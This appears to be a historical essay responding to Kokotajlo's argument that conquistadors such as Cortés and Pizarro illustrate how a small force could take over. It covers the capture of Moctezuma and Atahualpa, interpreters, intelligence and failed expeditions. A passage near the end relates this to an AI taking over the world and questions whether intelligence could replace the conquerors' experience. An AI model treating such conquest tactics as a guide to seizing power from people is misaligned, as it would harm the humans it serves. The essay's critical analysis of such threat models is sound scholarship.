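Kokotajlo thought the conquistadors owed their diplomatic cunning to experience. The best evidence is their habit of capturing the rulers of places they invaded. By the time Cortés entered Tenochtitlan in 1519, Spaniards in the Caribbean had been doing this for about 25 years, with mixed results.

### Hispaniola and Panama

Around 1495, Alonso de Hojeda commanded a fort in the gold district of Hispaniola. Caonabó, a powerful cacique (chief), besieged him there for thirty days, and Hojeda later took him prisoner. The royal chronicler Gonzalo Fernández de Oviedo, in an account Vassar College publishes in English, mentions an allegation that Hojeda had broken a promise to Caonabó. Bartolomé de las Casas, in his *Very Brief Account of the Destruction of the Indies* (1552), says the Spaniards used a trick to take Caonabó from his own house.

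Oviedo claimed this capture pacified the whole island, but he also described the war that followed it. Caonabó's brother raised more than 7,000 men and set out to capture Spaniards to exchange for Caonabó. Hojeda defeated the brother with fewer than 300 men, some on horseback, and captured him too. The Spaniards thought Caonabó would attract new followers whether they held him on the island or released him, so they put him on a ship to Spain, and he died at sea.

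In 1497 Columbus's brother Bartolomé learned that Guarionex, who ruled a densely populated valley on the same island, and other chiefs were about to attack a Spanish fort. Bartolomé had fewer than 400 men. At midnight his horsemen rode into the surrounding villages and carried off the chiefs, including Guarionex. Natural History's *Columbus, My Enemy* (1990) explains that the chiefs led their people in battle and also dealt with the spirits who could bring them success. In the morning, 5,000 men came to the fort unarmed and begged for their leaders' return.

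Bartolomé returned Guarionex to his people because the Spaniards could not collect tribute without chiefs. But his people trusted him less as he did more for the Spaniards. He lost their support in little more than a year and fled to the mountains, where Bartolomé hunted him down.

In 1503 Nicolás de Ovando, the governor of Hispaniola, used a friendly meeting to kill local leaders instead of holding them hostage. He took 60 horsemen and 300 foot soldiers to Xaraguá, in the west of the island, where Anacaona, Caonabó's widow, ruled. According to Las Casas, Ovando lured the lords who had come to welcome him into a straw building and had his men burn it down. Island Luminous, an online history of Haiti, adds that he gave the signal by touching the cross on his chest. His men later hanged Anacaona. Las Casas wanted the Crown to stop the conquests and often exaggerated numbers, so his figure of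 more than 300 lords may be too high.

Spaniards took the practice to Panama. In 1503 Bartolomé seized a cacique called Quibián as a hostage to protect a new settlement. Quibián escaped by jumping from the boat carrying him, and attacks by his people soon forced the Spaniards to leave. Vasco Núñez de Balboa had more success with another cacique, Careta. He pretended to march home, then returned at night and captured Careta in his village. He later released Careta and helped him fight a neighboring enemy, and the two became allies. In a letter of 1515, Balboa told the king that other captains' cruelty had left no peaceful cacique in the country except Careta. Balboa was trying to discredit those captains, but he had good reason to contrast their results with his own.

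Pizarro could have learned to capture a ruler without Cortés's example, though Kokotajlo concluded from Prescott that Pizarro designed his strategy around Cortés's experience. Herring, in *Art and Vision in the Inca Empire* (2015), describes luring a ruler into close quarters and attacking him as a tactic that Europeans had used in the Americas for decades. Before their conquests, Cortés had lived on Hispaniola from 1504 and then in Cuba, and Pizarro had served under Balboa. Covey (2019), in *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca*, traces Atahualpa's ransom to the medieval Iberian knights' custom of capturing nobles for money. Spanish forces had also captured the king of France in 1525.

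### What a captive ruler could provide

A few hundred Spaniards could not run an empire themselves. They relied on one or two interpreters, and most local lords had no reason to obey them. A captive ruler already had messengers and officials who were used to carrying out his orders. If they kept obeying him, his captors could get food and treasure without fighting for them. His subjects might also hold off attacking for fear that his captors would kill him, which would give Spanish reinforcements time to arrive.

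Cooperating kept the captive ruler alive, and he might hope for release. But orders that served the Spaniards also damaged his authority, as Guarionex found. His subjects could stop obeying him or choose another ruler.

### When did Cortés take Moctezuma prisoner?

In his second letter to the king, Cortés claimed that he arrested Moctezuma six days after reaching Tenochtitlan. His pretext was that a lord near the coast had killed some Spaniards on Moctezuma's orders. By his account, Moctezuma summoned the lord, Cortés had him burned alive in public, and Moctezuma spent that day in irons. Afterwards Moctezuma kept governing and even hunted under guard. He sent officials with Spaniards to collect gold from the provinces, and he had Cacama, the ruler of Texcoco, seized and handed over. Cortés reported that the king's fifth of the melted gold was about 32,400 pesos, which implies a total of roughly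 162,000.

Restall (2020), in *The Murder of Moctezuma*, argues that the Spaniards did not put Moctezuma in chains until open fighting began in May 1520, or perhaps until June. In his view, Cortés invented Moctezuma's surrender to justify the invasion, and Moctezuma had remained in charge of his city. Francis Brooks had argued in 1995 that Cortés invented the earlier arrest.

Restall is right to distrust Cortés, who had a legal motive for claiming control as early as possible. Restall's explanation of why Moctezuma kept several hundred armed strangers in his capital is weaker. He suggests that Moctezuma wanted to add them to his collections of animals and extraordinary people, which Letras Libres (2019) counts among Restall's inventive interpretations. Book Twelve of the Florentine Codex also contradicts Restall, recounting that the Spaniards took hold of Moctezuma as soon as they entered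 the palace and kept him under close watch. Its Nahua informants had no need to defend Cortés, but they had not belonged to Moctezuma's court and may have merged separate events.

The two sides may have had power over each other. The Spaniards could have killed Moctezuma at any time, but they lived on an island among his subjects, who could cut off their food supply and remove the bridges. So Moctezuma could have been under guard for months and still have made most of his own decisions.

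The date of Moctezuma's capture affects Kokotajlo's argument that Cortés could have won without smallpox, because that argument relied on Cortés having ruled Mexico for several months through the captive emperor. By Cortés's dates, he ruled this way for about six months before the city rebelled. By Restall's dates, Moctezuma was a prisoner for at most six weeks, nearly all of them during open war, when his orders no longer stopped the fighting. If Restall is right, Cortés owed his safety and food that winter to Moctezuma's hospitality.

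### Toxcatl and the choice of a new ruler

In May 1520, while Cortés was away fighting Narváez, Pedro de Alvarado let the Mexica hold Toxcatl, one of the main festivals of their year, in the courtyard of the great temple. While they danced, his men blocked the exits and attacked them with swords and lances. The Florentine Codex describes the Spaniards cutting off a drummer's hands and then his head. Estimates of the dead start at several hundred. Alvarado later said the Mexica had been planning to attack him after the festival.

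Many of those killed in the massacre were nobles and experienced warriors, the kind of men who normally carried out Moctezuma's orders. The massacre also removed people's main reason for restraint, the belief that obeying him would keep the peace. When Itzquauhtzin, the captive ruler of the neighboring city of Tlatelolco, told the crowd from the palace roof that Moctezuma wanted them to stop fighting, they answered with insults and arrows. The Mexica closed the market and besieged the Spaniards.

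Cortés returned to a hungry garrison in June. Several accounts say that he released Moctezuma's brother Cuitláhuac to reopen the market, and that Cuitláhuac led the attack instead. The Mexica did not have to accept a captive as their ruler for life, because leading nobles chose each ruler from the men of the royal family, and Cuitláhuac was an obvious candidate. He may not have been formally installed until after the Spaniards had fled, but the Mexica were already following him while Moctezuma was alive.

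Moctezuma died in late June. Restall sorts the accounts of his death into five versions. Cortés wrote that a stone from the crowd hit Moctezuma on the head and that he died three days later. Later writers blamed Mexica rebels who deliberately aimed at him, or followers of Cuauhtémoc, or Moctezuma himself for refusing food and treatment. In the fifth version, found in both Spanish and partly Indigenous sources, the Spanish captains killed him.

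Restall finds the fifth version by far the most credible, mainly because the captains killed Cacama, Itzquauhtzin and other captive lords at about the same time, which is a strong argument. His comparison with Hatuey is less useful, because Hatuey was not a hostage who had stopped being useful. Restall places his killing on Hispaniola, but Las Casas says the Spaniards burned him in Cuba, after a long pursuit, for resisting them. By late June, Moctezuma could no longer protect or feed anyone, and the Spaniards were about to flee at night along a causeway. They had good reason not to leave him behind alive and little reason to take him along.

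### The attack at Cajamarca

When Pizarro's company reached Cajamarca late on 15 November 1532, it found the town almost empty. Atahualpa was camped across the valley with an army that Spaniards estimated at 40,000 to 80,000 men. Pizarro sent horsemen to invite him to a meeting. According to Covey, they gave him presents and said that Pizarro would fight his enemies for him. Atahualpa gave them maize beer, which in Inca custom marked them as his subjects, and agreed to come the next day. What each side knew about the other helps explain why he let the Spaniards get so close.

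That night the Spaniards placed their guns on a platform in the main square and hid the cavalry in the surrounding buildings. They waited until late the next afternoon, and one witness recalled men wetting themselves in fear.

Atahualpa arrived on a litter with 5,000 or 6,000 attendants, who sang and cleared stones and grass from his path. Some of them carried slings, but most were unarmed. The veterans of his army were not with him, and many were still in the camp, waiting to join the procession. He found nobody in the square and sent men to look in the buildings. They found the Spaniards, and he demanded compensation for what the Spaniards had stolen on their march.

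Pizarro sent out a friar, Vicente de Valverde, with an interpreter and a religious book. When Atahualpa rejected the book, Valverde withdrew and Pizarro gave the signal. The guns fired and horsemen charged from the buildings into the crowd. Pizarro and his foot soldiers hacked at the men carrying Atahualpa's litter until it tipped over, and Pizarro dragged him away. No Spaniard died in the attack, which ended with the horsemen chasing people into the fields and killing them as they ran.

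Herring puts the dead at five or six thousand, while some participants reported about 2,000. Even the lower figure is around twelve dead for every Spaniard. The Spaniards did most of the killing with swords, lances and horses, helped by the crush in a walled square with few exits. Kokotajlo wrote that Pizarro killed the retinue "with a volley of gunfire", but Xerez counted only three men with handguns when the company set out for the highlands. A volley from them and a few small cannon could have caused panic, but it could not have killed 2,000 people.

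### The ransom

Atahualpa offered to fill a large room with gold, and two more with silver, in exchange for his freedom. Pizarro let him keep a court and continue ruling from Cajamarca. The empire's existing relay runners carried his orders, and his generals obeyed many of these orders even though this meant leaving the invaders alone. Three Spaniards went as far as Cuzco, which Quizquiz's army then held, and watched workers strip gold plates from the main temple. Hernando Pizarro rode to Jauja with about twenty horsemen and came back with Chalcuchima, whose army there could have destroyed them.

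The treasure took more than six months to collect. Xerez recorded 1,326,539 pesos of gold and 51,610 marks of silver after melting. At 4.6 grams to the peso and 230 grams to the mark, that is about 6.1 tonnes of gold and 11.9 tonnes of silver. The gold was worth roughly eight times what Cortés reported melting down in Tenochtitlan. Diego Maldonado, the horseman whose share Varon recorded, received nearly 36 kilograms of gold.

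Atahualpa could not command the loyalty of the Cuzco nobility. Covey stresses that he was a rebel general with no lawful claim to the throne, and that the Spaniards knew it. Herring replies that this argument suited both Huáscar's supporters and the men who had killed Atahualpa, and that Atahualpa's own generals regarded him as the rightful king. Their support mattered more to Pizarro than Atahualpa's legal title, because through them Atahualpa commanded the armies that could have attacked Cajamarca.

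### Huáscar's death and Atahualpa's execution

A captive could also use his messengers against his captors. The Spaniards wanted to meet Huáscar, who was still a prisoner of Atahualpa's generals, and Pizarro might have supported his claim to the throne. Atahualpa's men killed Huáscar before the meeting could happen. López de Gómara titled his chapter on the killing "Death of Huáscar, by order of Atahualpa", and most historians agree that Atahualpa sent the order from Cajamarca. No written order survives, and the Spaniards later used the killing to justify executing Atahualpa. But Atahualpa had a strong motive, since the Spaniards could easily have replaced him with Huáscar.

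By July 1533 the ransom and Almagro's reinforcements had arrived. The Spaniards were preparing to march on Cuzco, where Atahualpa's enemies would be more useful to them than he was. They accused him of secretly calling up an army, held a hasty trial and garroted him on 26 July. Covey finds little evidence for the charge. As their captive, Atahualpa had kept the Spaniards safe for more than eight months, during which their numbers roughly doubled.

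### The puppet Incas

The first ruler Pizarro crowned was Huáscar's brother Túpac Huallpa, who could win over lords who had hated Atahualpa. Crowning him also let Pizarro present himself as restoring the proper dynasty. But Atahualpa's generals had no reason to obey Túpac Huallpa, and he died within about three months.

Manco was more valuable because he could raise troops and labor around Cuzco, and for about a year he and the Spaniards shared an enemy in Quizquiz. Once Quizquiz was gone, Manco gained little from the arrangement, while Pizarro's brothers treated him as a source of gold. In April 1536 he asked Hernando Pizarro to let him leave the city, promising to bring back a golden statue of his father. Hernando agreed, and Manco joined the army gathering to besiege Cuzco. Paullu, the next puppet, lasted until his death in 1549, partly because his position depended on the Spaniards.

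### When the method worked

The two emperors' captivities differed on each of the conditions that seem to have mattered.

| Condition | Moctezuma | Atahualpa |
|---|---|---|
| His armed followers kept obeying him | Not after Toxcatl | Mostly, until his death |
| They had no one to put in his place | No; Cuitláhuac was available | Largely; his side had killed Huáscar and many of Huáscar's relatives |
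| They believed cooperation would save him | Not after Toxcatl | Yes, while they were collecting the ransom |
| The captors could get food and help from outside | No, once the Mexica closed the market and surrounded them | Yes; the road to the coast stayed open |

Two cases are too few to show which condition mattered most. Peru's civil war helped meet more than one of them, because it had put the strongest armies under men loyal to Atahualpa and eliminated many possible successors. In a united empire, a council in Cuzco would have been freer to name another Inca. Seizing the ruler also required a ruler whose orders people were used to following, and many peoples in the Americas had no such ruler.

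## What each side knew about the other

Moctezuma and Atahualpa both received reports about the Spaniards for weeks before letting them come close. During those weeks, the Spaniards asked about the rulers and their enemies, and they got nearly every answer through a few captive or enslaved interpreters.

### Aguilar and Malintzin

Cortés's first useful interpreter was Gerónimo de Aguilar, a Spaniard who survived a shipwreck in 1511 and then spent about eight years as a slave of the Maya in Yucatán. When he joined Cortés early in 1519, he spoke Yucatec Maya but no Nahuatl.

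Malintzin, whom the Spaniards called Marina and later writers La Malinche, spoke both Nahuatl and Maya. She was born around 1500 near the Gulf coast, east of the Aztec empire, probably to a noble Nahuatl-speaking family. As a child she was sold or kidnapped into slavery, and a Maya community in Tabasco eventually bought her. After Cortés won his battle there in March 1519, local leaders gave him twenty enslaved women, including her.

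Nobody in Cortés's company realized that Malintzin could interpret Nahuatl until Moctezuma's envoys arrived on the coast and Aguilar could not understand them. From then on Cortés spoke Spanish to Aguilar, who spoke Maya to Malintzin, who spoke Nahuatl to the envoys, and the replies came back through the same chain. The chain needed a fourth language among the Totonacs of Cempoala. The linguist Frances Karttunen thought it a wonder that they communicated at all.

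Malintzin soon learned Spanish, which made Aguilar unnecessary, though both were still interpreting at Tlaxcala in September. She also seems to have understood the formal speech of Nahua nobles, which was so unlike everyday Nahuatl that people had to study it. According to Díaz, Nahuas called Cortés "Malinche", after his interpreter.

He also credited Malintzin with uncovering the supposed plot at Cholula. In his version, a local noblewoman offered to save Malintzin from the coming attack and marry her to one of the noblewoman's own sons, and Malintzin told Cortés everything. Several historians think the Spaniards made this up to excuse the massacre.

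One reader of Kokotajlo's post suggested that this bottleneck helps explain why local rulers could not divide the Spaniards, since they could hardly approach a discontented captain without going through Malintzin. This is plausible for the months in Tenochtitlan, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Moctezuma exchanged messages with Narváez.

### The boys from the Peruvian coast

Cortés found his interpreters by luck, whereas Pizarro had his trained in advance. The Spanish had used this method since they first reached the Americas. Ríos Castaño (2005), in *Fictionalising interpreters*, quotes Columbus describing how he took people by force in the Bahamas in October 1492 so that they could learn Spanish and tell him about the country.

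Around 1526 Pizarro's pilot, Bartolomé Ruiz, met a trading raft loaded with silver vessels and cloth off the coast of what is now Ecuador. Xerez's account, in Markham's translation, says Ruiz brought back six people to learn Spanish. Pizarro later took two boys from Tumbes, whom the Spaniards named Felipillo and Martinillo. *7 myths of the spanish conquest 2*, a set of study notes on Restall's book, says the boys went to Spain with him in 1529. By the time Pizarro met Atahualpa, the boys had lived among Spaniards for about four years.

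The Spaniards' interpreters in Peru have a terrible reputation. Markham wrote in a note that they spoke "execrable Spanish and worse Quichua" (Quechua, the language of Inca government). The chronicler Garcilaso de la Vega, whose mother was Inca, compared the interpreting of one of them, Felipillo, to a parrot's. But Garcilaso never heard Felipillo, whom Almagro had executed in Chile before Garcilaso was born in 1539. Another chronicler, Pedro Cieza de León, accused Felipillo of mistranslating on purpose because he wanted one of Atahualpa's women, which conveniently shifted some of the blame for Atahualpa's death from the Spaniards who killed him to their interpreter. *O intérprete Felipillo entre incas e conquistadores*, a study of Felipillo's changing reputation, finds that writers have projected many different roles onto such interpreters.

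Historians disagree about which of the two boys interpreted when Valverde confronted Atahualpa at Cajamarca. Quechua was probably a second language for both boys and for many of the people they questioned, so *The Christian Book Episode*, a University of Stirling web page, suggests that messages may have passed through several speakers before they arrived. The page also raises the possibility that a Spaniard invented the scene with the book to show the king how badly Peru needed missionaries. Better interpreting would probably not have saved Atahualpa that afternoon, because Pizarro had hidden his horsemen around the square before anyone spoke.

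On the coast, the interpreters were good enough to be useful spies. In 1531 they warned Pizarro that the principal chief of Puná, who had received him with music and food, was secretly gathering warriors.

### Learning who hated whom

Cortés landed with little more than rumors of a rich empire inland. He first heard about Moctezuma's enemies from the Totonacs a few months later, in the summer of 1519. By August he knew that Tenochtitlan took tribute from resentful cities and that Tlaxcala was still fighting it. He learned much more that winter in Tenochtitlan, where he consulted Moctezuma's mapmakers and sent Spaniards to see nearby towns.

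Pizarro learned of local quarrels before he understood the one dividing the empire. The island of Puná was at war with Tumbes, and he tried to exploit this by freeing people from Tumbes whom the islanders had captured and handing over the captains who had burned Tumbes's villages. He expected Tumbes to be grateful, but men from there then seized and killed three Spaniards who were crossing by raft.

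As Pizarro travelled south and inland, coastal lords and Inca messengers told him that Huáscar was the acknowledged ruler in Cuzco. This was the most important news he received, and Covey finds it in the earliest eyewitness accounts. Atahualpa had committed atrocities in several of the coastal valleys the Spaniards crossed, so the lords there were glad to describe him as a usurper.

In both countries, the Spaniards learned about divisions mainly from people who wanted something done about them. They needed little skill to get this information but had few ways to check it. They did worse when they tried to force the truth out of people. Markham noticed that Hernando Pizarro mentioned torturing people for information three times in one letter, and that each time they lied to him.

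### The painters and the envoy

Moctezuma had a far better intelligence service than Cortés. Townsend's *Burying the White Gods* reports that Moctezuma had watchers posted along the coast from 1517, when the first Spanish ship appeared, two years before Cortés. Once Cortés landed, court painters recorded how many men, ships and "deer" (horses) he had. Aztec officials routinely used such pictures as records, including to keep count of distant provinces. Moctezuma also had messengers in every town on the Spaniards' route, some leaving for the capital as others returned. When Cortés arrived and began his usual sermon on Christianity, Moctezuma asked him to skip it because he had already heard it reported so often.

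Moctezuma could count the strangers on the beach, but he didn't know who they were. The friar Diego Durán, who used Nahua sources but wrote decades later, described him summoning sages from different parts of the empire to search their books and traditions, where they found nothing. One man did warn him that the first explorers had come only to scout a route and that others would follow. The warning was correct and very important, but Moctezuma had no way to estimate how many more men could arrive by sea.

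Information traveled much further in the other direction. Peter Martyr's collected reports on the Americas were in print by 1511. In July 1520, while Cortés was recovering from his flight along the causeway, the artist Albrecht Dürer admired Aztec goldwork at an exhibition in Brussels. For this reason, Townsend counts the printing press among the technologies that decided the war. The argument applies better to European society than to the conquistadors. Markham describes Hernando Pizarro as the highest-ranking man on the Peruvian expedition who could write, which means that Francisco Pizarro could not. Francisco must have learned most of what he knew about earlier conquests by talking to people.

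For a time, the Incas had their own source of information about the Spanish. Alonso de Molina, one of Pizarro's companions on the second voyage, stayed behind at Tumbes by agreement and died there before Pizarro came back. No account survives of what he told his hosts.

Atahualpa's envoy visited Pizarro's camp on 16 October 1532, a month before the attack at Cajamarca, and could examine the Spaniards up close. The fullest account of his report comes from Juan de Betanzos, a Spaniard who married into Atahualpa's family and wrote in the 1550s. In this account, the envoy says the strangers are ordinary men who eat, drink and mend their clothes, and he offers to have them killed. The family's wish to remember that someone had seen the danger may have shaped the story, but a low opinion of the Spaniards fits what Atahualpa did next.

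Atahualpa's envoy had seen the Spaniards marching and resting, but he had not seen sixty horsemen charge into a crowd. He also could not have known that Moctezuma, a ruler as powerful as Atahualpa, had died in Spanish hands twelve years earlier, or that more ships would sail from Panama as soon as news of gold arrived there.

### Did the Mexica take the Spaniards for gods?

*Burying the White Gods* argues against the familiar story that the Aztecs took Cortés for the god Quetzalcoatl, who had gone away to the east and promised to return in the year Cortés happened to land. Cortés never wrote that anyone thought him divine. López de Gómara, his former chaplain, was one of the first to make that claim in print, in 1552. The historian Susan Gillespie went through every sixteenth-century text that mentions Quetzalcoatl and found no complete version of the story before the 1560s, when Sahagún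 edited the Florentine Codex. Earlier texts contain pieces of it, such as a wandering human hero or a prophecy of return, but under other names.

The Codex itself undermines the coincidence of dates, because in it the Mexica also take Juan de Grijalva for Quetzalcoatl, and he explored the coast in 1518, a year before the god was due.

Some of Townsend's other arguments are weaker. She points out that Cholula, the one imperial city where Quetzalcoatl was especially important, was also the only one to mount a concerted attack on Cortés during his march. But the evidence for that attack comes from the men who massacred the Cholulans. Cortés's silence about being taken for a god is also inconclusive, since a Catholic captain might have hesitated to tell his king that people were worshipping him.

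The myth that the Nahuas took the Spaniards for gods has one real basis. Nahuas often called the Spaniards *teotl*, which Spanish writers translated as "god", but the word could also mean a capricious spirit or a person who impersonated a deity in a ceremony. In a story Díaz tells, Cortés sent some Totonacs to war with an old musketeer named Heredia, who was lame, scarred and blind in one eye, and passed him off as a *teule* (the Spanish form of the word) who would kill the Mexica. The story makes sense only with the wider meaning, since Heredia might have passed for a sorcerer but hardly for a god.

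Nahuas also needed a name for the newcomers. They normally identified people by their city or their social role, and these men had no known city and no place in local society. Nahuas later called the Spaniards *Caxtilteca*, people of Castile. The friar Motolinía wrote that after the war the Spaniards told everyone to call them "Christians" instead of *teules*, and that some conquistadors complained because they had liked being called *teules*.

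How people treated the Spaniards is better evidence of whether they thought them gods than what they called them. Moctezuma sent sorcerers, who were used against human enemies. The historian Inga Clendinnen found that Mexica warriors killed captured Spaniards with a blow to the back of the head, as they did criminals. In Peru, Andeans called the Spaniards *viracochas*, after a creator god, but Atahualpa ordered them out of the buildings at Cajamarca and demanded compensation for what they had stolen.

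Kokotajlo had already rejected the story that native people mistook the Spanish for white gods, so disproving it doesn't weaken his argument. If anything, it strengthens it, because a conquest that depended on a religious mistake would be a poor precedent for anything else.

### Moctezuma's speech

If Moctezuma did not believe the Spaniards were gods, it is harder to understand why he would have handed over his empire in a speech of welcome. Cortés quoted the speech at length in his second letter, but he had a legal use for it, which is a reason to doubt him.

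Cortés probably did not invent all of Moctezuma's speech. Townsend notes that it follows the style of Nahua court oratory. The speech also mentions that the Mexica had migrated to the region and that earlier kings had gone into exile, which a Spaniard would hardly have known so early. Moctezuma also says in it that his enemies have exaggerated, that his houses are made of stone and lime instead of gold, and that he is flesh and blood like his visitors. Cortés had no obvious reason to invent the claim that his new vassal was less rich than people said, while Moctezuma had good reason to make it. Townsend thinks Moctezuma was also telling the Spaniards, very politely, that he did not believe they were gods either.

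Nahua nobles showed courtesy by lowering themselves and exalting their guests, so a very confident host could offer a guest his house and throne out of politeness. If Moctezuma made such an offer, Malintzin translated it into Maya or into Spanish, which she had been learning for a few months, and Cortés wrote down his version almost a year later. He may have heard a surrender because he needed one, or he may have understood the offer and deliberately misreported it. We can't tell which from the surviving evidence.

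### Why Moctezuma let them in

Moctezuma first tried to keep the Spaniards away. According to Townsend, he offered them yearly tribute if they would turn back and apparently tried at least twice to have them killed while they were still far from his capital. When both failed, he had to choose between fighting near the capital and receiving them inside it.

Townsend argues that Moctezuma could not risk a fight. He had learned from reports that the Spaniards won on open ground. Even if his army overwhelmed them, it would have suffered enormous losses in front of subject cities that obeyed him because he seemed unbeatable. López de Gómara gave a similar reason, writing that Moctezuma feared a rising by the Otomí, the Tlaxcalans and others. This explanation is consistent with the defection of cities once the empire looked weak. It may overstate what Moctezuma knew, since Hassig thinks the Tlaxcalans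 had come close to destroying the Spaniards only two months before. But Moctezuma also knew that the Tlaxcalans, his oldest enemies, had joined Cortés after that fight.

It was also a bad time of year for Moctezuma to raise an army. The Spaniards arrived on 8 November, before the harvest was in and the usual campaigning season had begun, and waiting a few weeks would have made it easier. López de Gómara added that attacking a few men who called themselves ambassadors seemed dishonorable. Moctezuma may also simply have wanted to look at them. Mexica rulers had long invited enemy lords to ceremonies in Tenochtitlan to frighten them with the city's size and wealth, and he could expect it to frighten Cortés too.

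Bringing the Spaniards into the island city of Tenochtitlan made military sense for Moctezuma, because his people could stop feeding them and remove the bridges. The Mexica defeated them in almost exactly this way in June 1520.

Moctezuma's mistake was to put himself within the Spaniards' reach. He had less excuse for this than for letting them into the city, because he already knew some of what they did to their hosts. Cortés had taken several chiefs hostage on the coast to protect the men he left at Veracruz, and the massacre at Cholula had happened only weeks before. Moctezuma could have lodged the Spaniards under guard and met them rarely, among his own soldiers. Perhaps he thought nobody would try to take him hostage in the middle of Tenochtitlan. It was close to suicidal, and most of the men who came with Cortés did die as a result.

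### Why Atahualpa came to the square

Atahualpa had more reason for confidence. He had just won a civil war and had at least 40,000 men with him against Pizarro's 168. Just the attendants he took into Cajamarca outnumbered the Spaniards thirty to one. He let the Spaniards climb into the mountains unopposed, which took them away from their ships and brought them to his army.

Atahualpa also seems to have thought the visitors had acknowledged his authority by accepting his maize beer. Covey thinks he went to the square the next day to confirm in public that these foreigners were now his subjects, which called for a slow procession with singing rather than an assault on the town by his veterans.

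Miguel de Estete, a Spaniard at Cajamarca, wrote that Atahualpa admitted as a prisoner that he had planned to capture the Spaniards, breed their horses, sacrifice some of the men and castrate others to guard his women. Spaniards had a motive to repeat this story, because it made the ambush look like self-defense. It is still compatible with Covey's reading, since Atahualpa might have meant to accept their submission first and decide afterwards which of them to keep alive.

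In Xerez's account, quoted in *The Christian Book Episode*, Atahualpa told Valverde that he knew how the Spaniards had behaved on their march and what they had done to local chiefs. They had already treated chiefs much as they were about to treat him on two occasions. On Puná, Pizarro had seized the principal chief and three of his sons in their own village. On the river Chira, a few months before Cajamarca, he seized two chiefs whom he accused of plotting against him, and burned one of them alive with the leading men of both communities.

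Given what Atahualpa knew, it was reasonable to invite 168 Spaniards into a valley full of his soldiers, but it was reckless to enter a walled square with an unarmed escort when he could not see where they were. When he found the square empty, he thought they might have run away, but he had misjudged their nerve. They were terrified, as he probably guessed, but they had nowhere to run, and they had a chance of winning because of their horses, which he had never seen used in battle.

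### Was experience the deciding advantage?

Kokotajlo thought so many successful conquerors came from one corner of Europe in one generation because "they had experience with this sort of thing, whereas locals didn't". He presumed, for example, that Pizarro had learned from Cortés. He did not believe the conquerors could all have been born exceptional commanders.

It is reasonable to presume that Pizarro learned from Cortés the idea of taking a ruler hostage. Both men were in Spain in the late 1520s, and Kokotajlo, drawing on Prescott, reports that Pizarro consulted Cortés there. But no record of their conversation survives, and Pizarro could have learned the idea elsewhere, for example under Balboa. Covey adds that Pizarro's men knew ballads in which El Cid held noble captives for ransom, and that the pope had surrendered to Habsburg soldiers in 1527.

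Pizarro's conduct on the coast is better evidence, because he applied the lesson there before he reached Cajamarca. After the executions on the Chira, he spared the chief of Lachira. Xerez explained that the man seemed less guilty, and that if he died too, both provinces "would remain without a head, and would be lost". Pizarro already understood that a chief was more useful to him alive and in his debt. He had also seen the method fail on Puná, where the islanders attacked him the morning after he seized their chief, and he spent twenty days fighting them.

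There is no sign that any Inca leader had heard of the fall of Tenochtitlan, which happened eleven years before Cajamarca. Spaniards wrote the early accounts and may not have asked, but Atahualpa's behavior also suggests that he didn't know. Kokotajlo listed three mistakes that he thought the Incas would have avoided if they had known about Mexico: they let Pizarro through the mountains, Atahualpa came to the square unarmed, and his generals kept obeying him after his capture.

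The second of these is the most convincing. Atahualpa knew that Pizarro seized village chiefs, but he would have learned from Moctezuma's fate that Spaniards also seized emperors surrounded by their armies. Knowing what happened in Mexico might also have changed the first decision, because 168 men seem more dangerous if hundreds more will follow. The third is less clear. Chalcuchima and Quizquiz could have been as suspicious as Kokotajlo wanted and still have hesitated to risk their ruler's death, particularly when Huáscar's supporters were waiting for a chance to recover.

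In a later comment, Kokotajlo imagined the Aztecs spending twenty years as invisible observers in Spain and Hispaniola. He thought they would then have crushed Cortés and many larger invasions after him. They would certainly have kept Moctezuma away from Cortés. But their subjects would still have been resentful, Tlaxcala would still have been short of salt, and watching ships would not have given them a navy. The idea is most plausible if the Aztecs also used those years to train men with pikes and make peace with their neighbors, but those advantages go well beyond information.

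Two cases partly test whether knowing more about the Spaniards would have saved the defenders. By the summer of 1520 the Mexica knew what Spaniards did to rulers and to guests. They used that knowledge well, choosing a new leader and driving the invaders out, but they lost the city a year later. Manco had lived among the Spaniards for more than two years when he rebelled in 1536. He understood their horses well enough to fight them in gorges, but he still failed to take Cuzco. Both the Mexica and Manco gained their experience too late, when the Spaniards already had allies and a port that could receive reinforcements.

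Experience also did little to stop the Spaniards from making terrible decisions. Alvarado had served in the Caribbean before he ordered the massacre at Toxcatl, which nearly destroyed the expedition. Soto was a veteran of Central America when he mutilated the envoys from Tarma.

Kokotajlo's thesis is therefore strongest for the first meeting, when the Spaniards had practice at seizing rulers and the other side had never seen it done to a ruler of comparable power. That meeting decided nearly everything at Cajamarca but much less in Mexico. The thesis explains less about how the Spaniards found allies, who usually understood local politics better than the Spaniards did.

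The Spaniards' experience also complicates Kokotajlo's larger argument, because presumably no AI would have experience of taking over the world. He conceded this and suggested that "perhaps an intelligence advantage would give it the same benefits". The conquests offer no evidence that intelligence can substitute for experience in this way. Spaniards had been trying to seize the rulers of one people after another for almost forty years, so Pizarro did not have to work out from first principles that doing so might paralyze an army.

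## Failed expeditions and the choice of cases

Kokotajlo denied that he had cherry-picked Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso. He argued that three such victories by men from one small region in one generation could hardly be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors did not have "many failed attempts and a few successes". But of eighteen well-known Spanish expeditions on the American mainland that set out between 1517 and 1541, twelve failed. Several of the failed expeditions had more men and horses than Pizarro took to Cajamarca.

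### From Yucatán to Florida

In February 1517 Francisco Hernández de Córdoba sailed from Cuba to Yucatán with about 110 men. Maya warriors killed roughly half of them, most in one battle at Champotón, and Córdoba died of his wounds soon after returning to Cuba. Díaz, who was there, recalled that arrows wounded fifteen men at the start of one fight. Bow vs. Musket's *The Spanish Conquest of Mexico, part 1* (2021) suggests, based on Díaz's descriptions, that the company had no armor.

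Four expeditions to what is now the southeastern United States also failed. Juan Ponce de León, the conqueror of Puerto Rico, took about 200 colonists to Florida in 1521. The Calusa, who lived on the southwest coast, drove them off, and he died of an arrow wound. Ayllón, the judge who had reported the smallpox outbreak to King Charles, settled about 600 people on the coast of modern Georgia or South Carolina in 1526. Hunger, cold and disease killed him and most of the others within months.

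Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten at Cempoala, landed near Tampa Bay in 1528. He sent his ships along the coast and marched inland with about 300 men, but they never found the ships again. They built crude boats to escape hunger, sickness and attacks by the Apalachee, but most of the boats were wrecked at sea. Four of the men reached Mexico City in 1536.

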